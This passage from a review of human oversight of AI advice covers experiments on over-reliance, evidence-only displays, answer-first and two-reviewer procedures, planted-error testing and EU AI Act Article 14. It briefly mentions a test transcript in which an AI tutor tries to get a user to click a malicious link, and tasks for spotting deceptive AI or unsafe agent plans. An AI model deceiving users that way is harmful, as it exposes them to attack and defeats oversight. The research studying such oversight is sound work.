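Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared a wider range of displays. Their participants checked the accuracy of single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini, such as the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". They could get help from an AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected short quotations from the results, reasoned about each claim and judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct verdicts.

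The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and individual participants working alone were right on 75.1%. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for sentences on which people could still help. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common judgement as the AI's answer. They used the share of runs that agreed with this answer as the AI's confidence, and gave people the sentences for which it was 62% or less.

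This procedure selected 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and about 92% of the rest. The majority vote of unaided people was right on about 71% of the 280. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so these figures may exaggerate people's advantage on new ones.

Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, then worked on a set that included these 280 sentences. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. Unaided people were right 67.3% of the time. Only search results with selected quotations raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). People also did significantly better with this display than with the AI's judgement and stated confidence (p = 0.043) or with a one-turn debate that showed the AI's full case for each verdict (p = 0.003). It was not significantly better than the remaining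 displays.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 45% | about 0.95 |

The 45% and the $d'$ values are calculated from the published accuracies. The calculation counts every wrong rating as agreement with the AI if the AI also got that sentence wrong.

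Showing only the quotations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgement raised accuracy further on sentences the AI judged correctly, but sharply lowered it on those it got wrong. Discrimination was little better with the full display than with no help, so the display's main effect was to make people agree with the AI.

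By the break-even formula, people would reach more correct verdicts with the full display than with quotations alone if the AI were right on more than about $19/(6.7+19) = 74\%$ of the sentences. It was right far less often on the 280 sentences. The best display therefore depends on which cases people receive, and Jain and colleagues found that other displays did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. People would still catch fewer of the AI's errors with the full display.

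With the debate display, people were about as accurate as they were without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. They may have ignored the display. It contained twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

The benefit of quotations is uncertain. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays against unaided work, and the p-value of 0.023 for quotations would not remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. In a later round, when participants had more practice, unaided accuracy on the same sentences had risen to 74.1% and quotations no longer improved it. The complete output, with reasoning, judgement and confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). People who have learned to do the task themselves seem to benefit less from any of these displays, and seeing the model's judgement seems more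 likely to reduce their accuracy.

Jain and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unlike the bonuses in the maze experiments, this one did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and judgement were still much less accurate than unaided people with the same bonus (p < 0.001). Perhaps they could not find the errors however hard they tried, or perhaps a bonus that depended on a whole batch of ratings gave them little reason to look harder at any one sentence.

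### The model's two most likely answers

A designer can also show several candidates instead of a single verdict. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual searches, long documents and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and reported results for 122 of them.

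In the "top two" display, participants saw the question with the model's two most likely answers and a brief explanation of each. They then gave their own answer, which could be neither of the two. For another group, the model divided each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and proposed an answer to each. People supplied answers where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

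| | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Showing participants the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7). Participants adopted the AI's suggestion in 77.0% of cases where the model was right and 61.0% where it was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues conclude that the display caused over-reliance.

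The adoption figures evidently include people who chose the better of the two candidates, because 22.0% of the participants who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong still got the question right. If so, about 48% of all answers to the questions the model got wrong were wrong suggestions from the model ($0.61 \times 0.78$). Some of the people who gave those answers would have made the same mistake alone, since unaided participants got fewer than one in five of these questions right. Accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong, whereas it did fall when Jain and colleagues showed reasoning with a judgement. The firmer conclusion is that two candidates helped people recognise a right answer but did little to help them find one the model had missed.

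People also seemed to favour whichever suggestion came first. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues examined questions where a correct suggestion was available but most participants failed to choose it. In two of the sources, the correct answer was often the second suggestion. Anchoring could explain this, but participants may also have reasonably assumed that the first suggestion was more likely to be correct. Only seven of the questions examined came from those two sources.

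Dividing questions into subtasks did not improve accuracy overall. It seemed to help with questions that required several facts, where people could look up each one. It failed on every transcript in the deception tests. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned the question into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and cats, and nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. These results are weak evidence of how readily people accept advice, because the model, not the participant, wrote the final answer.

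On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that passed only low-confidence cases to people would therefore have left many of the model's errors unchecked.

### Why quotations without a verdict might help

Quotations might help because they inform readers, or because quotations shown without a verdict give readers nothing to agree with. The results from Jain and colleagues suggest that both reasons contribute, in different comparisons.

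People who saw quotations without the AI's verdict did better than people who had no help. Neither group saw a verdict, so its absence cannot explain the difference. The quotations could have hinted at the AI's view, because they came from a run in which the AI had reached its final judgement, and the software required the AI's reasoning to cite every one of them. But if people had just followed the hint, they should have done worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and they did not.

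Selecting the quotations also seems to have mattered. They were copied word for word from the search results, but showing people the search results alone brought no improvement. People who saw only the results had the same passages among many others, and they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. This fits the account based on the effort of checking, since the AI had done the tedious part of the search and left the judgement to the reader.

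A cue to agree probably matters in the comparison with fuller displays. Quotations shown with reasoning and a judgement lowered accuracy on the AI's errors by 0.77 on the statistical model's log-odds scale. A judgement alone, or quotations and reasoning without a judgement, lowered it by 0.17 to 0.34, and these effects were not significant. A judgement and an argument for it may therefore mislead people more together than either does alone, although Jain and colleagues did not test this directly. Bo and colleagues likewise found less over-reliance when they withheld the answer but kept the argument.

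None of the displays showed the quotations with only the AI's verdict added. Testing that version would show how much the verdict harms accuracy when readers have the same evidence and no argument. If readers' accuracy where the AI was wrong fell from 64% towards 45%, the verdict would be the main problem, but if it stayed near 64%, the AI's reasoning would be the more likely cause.

A further test would sort the sentences by which verdict the quotations support. Jain and colleagues sorted them by whether the AI's final judgement was right, but the AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Independent readers who see only the quotations could judge which verdict the quotations support. If quotations work by informing people, accuracy should rise above the unaided level when they support the right verdict and fall below it when they support the wrong one. If they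 work only because the AI's verdict is missing, accuracy should stay near the unaided level in both cases.

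## Review procedures and what they imply for human oversight

An organisation can change its review procedure without changing the AI's advice. It can ask reviewers to answer before the advice appears, show the advice only when their answer differs from it, or bring in a second reviewer. Researchers have tested these procedures, mostly to see whether they reduce over-reliance. The choice between them should depend on the reviewers' purpose, because the procedure that produces the most correct decisions can also let more of the AI's errors through.

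### Answering before the advice appears

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnosis.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them (p = 0.07, which met the study's threshold of 0.1). The table covers only findings on which experts tend to agree, where the right answer is most certain.

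| | Flags visible from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 2.06 | 1.97 |

Each finding was either present or absent, so the second row is also the rate at which the radiologists caught the AI's errors. Answering first made them slightly less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and left their discrimination between its right and wrong answers about the same. The four-point difference on the AI's errors could easily be due to chance, since the two rates have standard errors of 2 and 4 points.

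After giving their own answers, the radiologists changed only 5% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, although the AI was more accurate than they were. The timing of the advice seemed to matter less for critical findings. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into critical diagnoses, but they added this analysis after seeing the main results.

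Answering first did not detectably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The main drawback was that radiologists who answered first rated the AI less favourably. They called it useful on 17% of images, against 36% in the other group (p = 0.11), and rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, against 4.2 (p = 0.05).

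The experiment on student dropout by Spillner and colleagues had the opposite result, with more over-reliance among people who answered first. Their odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times those of other participants, and the increase appeared with and without explanations. They also took longer to finish the study, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8.

The results may conflict because people differed in how firmly they held their first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, the radiologists almost never gave way, while the online participants did about a third of the time. Asking for an answer first may protect people who have grounds for their opinion but do little for those who are guessing. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and the simulated AI was wrong about the same four students for every participant, so the online result may partly reflect those four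 cases.

### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

A review procedure could also show reviewers less of the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI's verdicts came from a real face-recognition model and were right for 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. When they had to press the key, they did so only 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two procedures. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask for the verdict (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but not significantly. People who asked for the verdict were especially likely to follow it, probably because they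 asked when they were unsure.

Another 77 people always saw the verdict but had to ask for a score showing how similar the AI judged the two faces to be. They asked 13% of the time, and when they did, they followed the verdict less often than when the score appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict. A reviewer who asks for more information may therefore be either undecided or suspicious, depending on what the system has already shown.

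In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. The figures below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of responses.

| | Verdict shown immediately | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Final answer differed from the AI when it was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
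| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people did significantly better with the disagreement-only procedure when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, however, the final answers showed more over-reliance and less under-reliance.

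Their conclusion makes more sense for cases where participants saw advice that contradicted their answer. When the AI was wrong and the participant was right, the participant kept the right answer 84% of the time. But for 26% of the AI's errors, the participant had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted them to reconsider.

These shared mistakes weaken the procedure, but they don't fully explain why it caught fewer errors. People who saw the verdict immediately judged the same pairs and would probably have made many of the same mistakes. The rest of the loss came from people who abandoned a correct answer. On the pairs the AI got wrong, participants were right 74% of the time before seeing any verdict and 62% of the time after learning that the AI disagreed.

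### Two people who never see the advice

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately, so that the person receives no advice. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers estimated how this procedure would perform by pairing people from ten existing datasets who had answered without help, and compared the result with the performance of people who had received AI advice.

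The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI also explained its advice, the procedure still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time. The least accurate people gained the most from the procedure, about 8 points compared with 2 for the most accurate.

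But the procedure caught fewer of the AI's errors. It was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

This follows from the rule itself, because two people have to disagree with the AI before they can overrule it. Suppose there are two options and each person is right with probability $p_H$, independently of the other and of the AI. The procedure then corrects an AI error with probability

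$$p_H^2,$$

and keeps a correct AI answer with probability

$$1-(1-p_H)^2.$$

If people are right 70% of the time, the procedure corrects 49% of the AI's errors and keeps 91% of its correct answers. A single independent reviewer with the final say would correct 70% of the errors but also overturn 30% of the correct answers. In practice, people's judgments are not independent, because people tend to get the same cases wrong. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person supported the first only 47% of the time.

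An organisation more worried about errors could investigate every disagreement instead of letting a second person settle it. On 1,000 items from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer, who is right 70% of the time, would flag 70 of the 100 errors along with 270 correct answers. Someone would then have to investigate all 340 items.

The ten-dataset comparison doesn't show whether people should answer before or after seeing advice. In at least two of the datasets, on deepfake videos and on predicting rearrests, the people who received advice had also given their own answer first. The procedure also takes more labour, since 22% to 49% of cases need a second person. Nobody in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know that a person and the AI had disagreed, and might treat the case differently.

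### Forced deliberation

Answering first is one of several *cognitive forcing* methods, which are designed to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Other methods make people wait for the advice or ask for it. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people make choices about nutrition. According to Spillner and colleagues, forcing methods reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with the advice did, but people reported less trust in the system.

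Kokje and colleagues point out that the 2021 study reported the results of its forcing methods together, so it is hard to tell which worked. Fogliato and colleagues add that such methods have improved decisions but taken extra time.

### Explanations that depend on the reviewer's trust

A system could show explanations only when they are likely to help. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026; first released February 2025) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence, answered again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

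These ratings predicted how people treated the next advice they disagreed with. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore changed the display according to the last trust rating. When trust was below 5, the system added an argument for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. The table shows the changes relative to participants who never saw explanations, counting only low-trust problems for the supporting arguments and only high-trust problems for the counter-explanations. The ranges cover two groups who answered science questions and one group of doctors.

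| | Supporting argument at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Rejection of correct advice fell by 13–31% | Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10–23% |
| Both reliance errors added together | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The 38% figure often quoted from this work is the top of a range and applies only to moments of low trust. The middle row adds the share of correct advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice they accepted, so it gives the two rates equal weight even when wrong advice is rare.

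Showing the same explanations every time helped less and sometimes did harm. For example, showing the doctors supporting arguments on every problem made them less accurate. This suggests that timing matters, but the groups contained only 20 to 30 people, and few of them had low trust at any given moment. The explanations also affected later trust ratings, so comparing the low-trust moments is not like comparing randomly assigned groups.

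People who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the argument's effect may have come from the pause. In a separate test with the science questions, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no added text, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" before it gave its advice did not help when trust was low.

Using this method at work would be difficult. The participants rated their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately from people's behaviour alone. Participants also found out immediately whether the AI had been right, which a reviewer of job applications or scans may not learn for months, if ever.

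### Raising average accuracy or catching rare errors

Some organisations employ reviewers to increase the number of correct decisions, while others want a safeguard against occasional serious mistakes. The face-matching results show how these aims can favour different procedures. When people saw the verdict only after disagreeing with it, they kept about 16 more correct verdicts per 1,000 pairs, but also accepted about 7 more wrong ones, than when they saw it immediately. Delaying the verdict would therefore suit an organisation that counted only correct decisions, but showing it immediately would be better for one that considered accepting a wrong verdict more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

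A larger study found the same conflict on tasks related to AI safety. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The researchers used the most common answer from three people as the human answer.

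Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A reviewer who always chose correctly between their answers would have scored 78.0%, so human review could in principle improve accuracy a great deal.

The researchers tried two forms of help. One showed up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The other used Google's Gemini to divide the task into subtasks and fill in the answers it was confident about.

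| | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

People corrected far fewer of the model's errors when they saw the candidates or worked through subtasks, even though the candidates barely changed overall accuracy and the subtasks slightly improved it. In one set of tasks, unaided people recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for people who saw the candidates and 84.9% for those who worked through subtasks. People who saw the candidates therefore missed about 19% of unsafe plans, while unaided people missed about 10%, although those who saw the candidates were better at recognising safe plans.

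Shi and colleagues caution that this is an observational comparison, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The drop is still hard to dismiss because it was large and appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

The candidates appeared in random order without Sonnet's confidence, so the display did not reveal which one was Sonnet's top answer. When that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time in one deception task and 16% in a task about emotional conversations, compared with 33% for random guessing among three. The order of the answers can't explain this, so either the wrong answer came with a more convincing rationale, or people tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

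Software could also choose between the person's answer and the model's in each case. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

### Options for designers

An organisation that uses reviewers to raise average accuracy should first check whether reviewers with AI advice are more accurate than the AI alone. In the face-matching experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict immediately scored 92.3%, while the AI alone would have scored 92.5%, so on average the reviewers did not improve accuracy. If reviewers do improve accuracy, and the AI is usually more accurate than they are on their own, a format that encourages agreement with the AI may well be the best choice.

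The table below lists the main options for reviewers who are meant to catch errors. The second column describes the evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers with each option.

| Option | Strength of evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the verdict but keep the argument | Moderate. Acceptance of wrong advice fell clearly on both tasks tested by Bo and colleagues | On one of the tasks, people ignored good advice just as readily |
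| Show evidence only | Limited. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people caught more errors than with the AI's full reasoning and verdict, but not clearly more than with no help | The gain in accuracy disappeared once people had practised |
| Argue both sides | Weak when the verdict is visible, as in the small experiment by Palod and colleagues. Better when it is hidden, as in the study by Si and colleagues | People accept less correct advice too |
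| Person answers first, then sees the advice | Mixed. Studies have found both less and more over-reliance | Reviewers may resent the tool or ignore its good advice |

Showing reviewers only the evidence seems the most promising starting point where the AI can find relevant documents, because it is the only option here that improved accuracy when the AI was right without a detectable loss when it was wrong. A designer could also require the reviewer to record a verdict before seeing the AI's. The software could then send every disagreement to a second person, with instructions to investigate rather than just cast a deciding vote. None of the experiments described here tested this combination, which is inferred from separate results. It would also miss any error that the reviewer and the AI shared, so someone would need to check a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

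### Testing with planted errors

An organisation can measure its own error-catching rate by planting wrong advice among reviewers' ordinary work and counting how often they reject it. To compare two formats, it would assign them at random and plant the same kinds of error in both. The number of planted errors needed for each format is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

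where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error-catching rates. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall from 50% to 38%, as in the invented example of formats A and B, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25+0.2356)}{0.12^2} \approx 265.$$

Detecting a fall half as large would take about 1,080 per format. With 50 per format, a test would have a 23% chance of detecting the fall from 50% to 38%, so a manager who found no significant difference would have learned very little.

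Repeated judgements by the same reviewer raise the number of planted errors needed, as in the proposed experiment on answer order. If each reviewer judges 20 planted errors and the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer is 0.1, the number needed is multiplied by $1+19\times0.1=2.9$, which gives about 770 planted errors and 39 reviewers per format. Having every reviewer use both formats would reduce these numbers, because each person could be compared with themselves.

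Relying on naturally occurring errors would take much longer. A system that gets one answer in fifty wrong makes 265 errors in about 13,250 items, and someone would have to establish the right answer to every item to find the errors.

Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes. The best source is past errors, with the text the system produced at the time. Errors that staff invent may be too obvious. For example, Park and colleagues found that people noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps, so a test made up only of contradictions would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

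The test also needs advice that someone has confirmed is correct, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. About 290 correct items per format would be enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 70% to 80%, before allowing for differences between reviewers.

Too many planted errors would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which people adjusted their reliance to a face-matching system's accuracy without being told what it was. Reviewers can reasonably know that tests take place, as long as they can't tell which items are tests. The software must remove each planted answer before anyone acts on it.

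### What acceptance logs can show

Most review software can record whether people accept each piece of advice, how long they take and whether they open the explanation. These logs are cheap to collect and cover real work. If an organisation assigns formats at random, it can use the logs to test whether one format makes people accept more advice or decide faster. The logs can also reveal reviews that cannot have been careful, such as when someone accepts a two-page argument after three seconds.

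However, nobody can work out the error-catching rate from a log without knowing which advice was wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a new format raises overall acceptance from 68% to 78.2%, as in the invented example. Any of the following could have happened.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old format | 70% | 50% | 68% |
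| New format, catching fewer errors | 80% | 62% | 78.2% |
| New format, catching as many errors | 81.3% | 50% | 78.2% |
| New format, catching more errors | 82.4% | 40% | 78.2% |

Later outcomes can fill in some of the missing information, but often only for one kind of decision. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid theirs. A log is more useful if reviewers answer before they see the advice, because it then records how often they change their minds, though not whether the changes were improvements.

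The trials of review procedures in this section all used data from experiments, not logs of systems in everyday use. An organisation with a deployed system could learn more by combining its logs with planted errors and an expert check of a random sample of accepted advice.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly and decide to disregard or override it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This requirement applies particularly to systems that give recommendations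 for people to act on.

Article 14 does not prescribe a format for advice or set a minimum rate for catching errors. A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning or a training course, but training in AI literacy did not protect the physicians in the trial that Sánchez describes. A test with planted errors would give much more direct evidence of whether oversight works.

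The article does specify a procedure for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must generally verify and confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for some policing and border uses, and it doesn't cover one-to-one identity checks like those in the face-matching experiments.

This rule requires two people to accept the AI's answer, whereas the procedure that Berger and colleagues propose requires two to overrule it. If the two people judged independently and each caught half of the wrong matches, only a quarter of those would get past both. But if each accepted 70% of the correct matches, both would accept only 49% of them.

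The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were mostly due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
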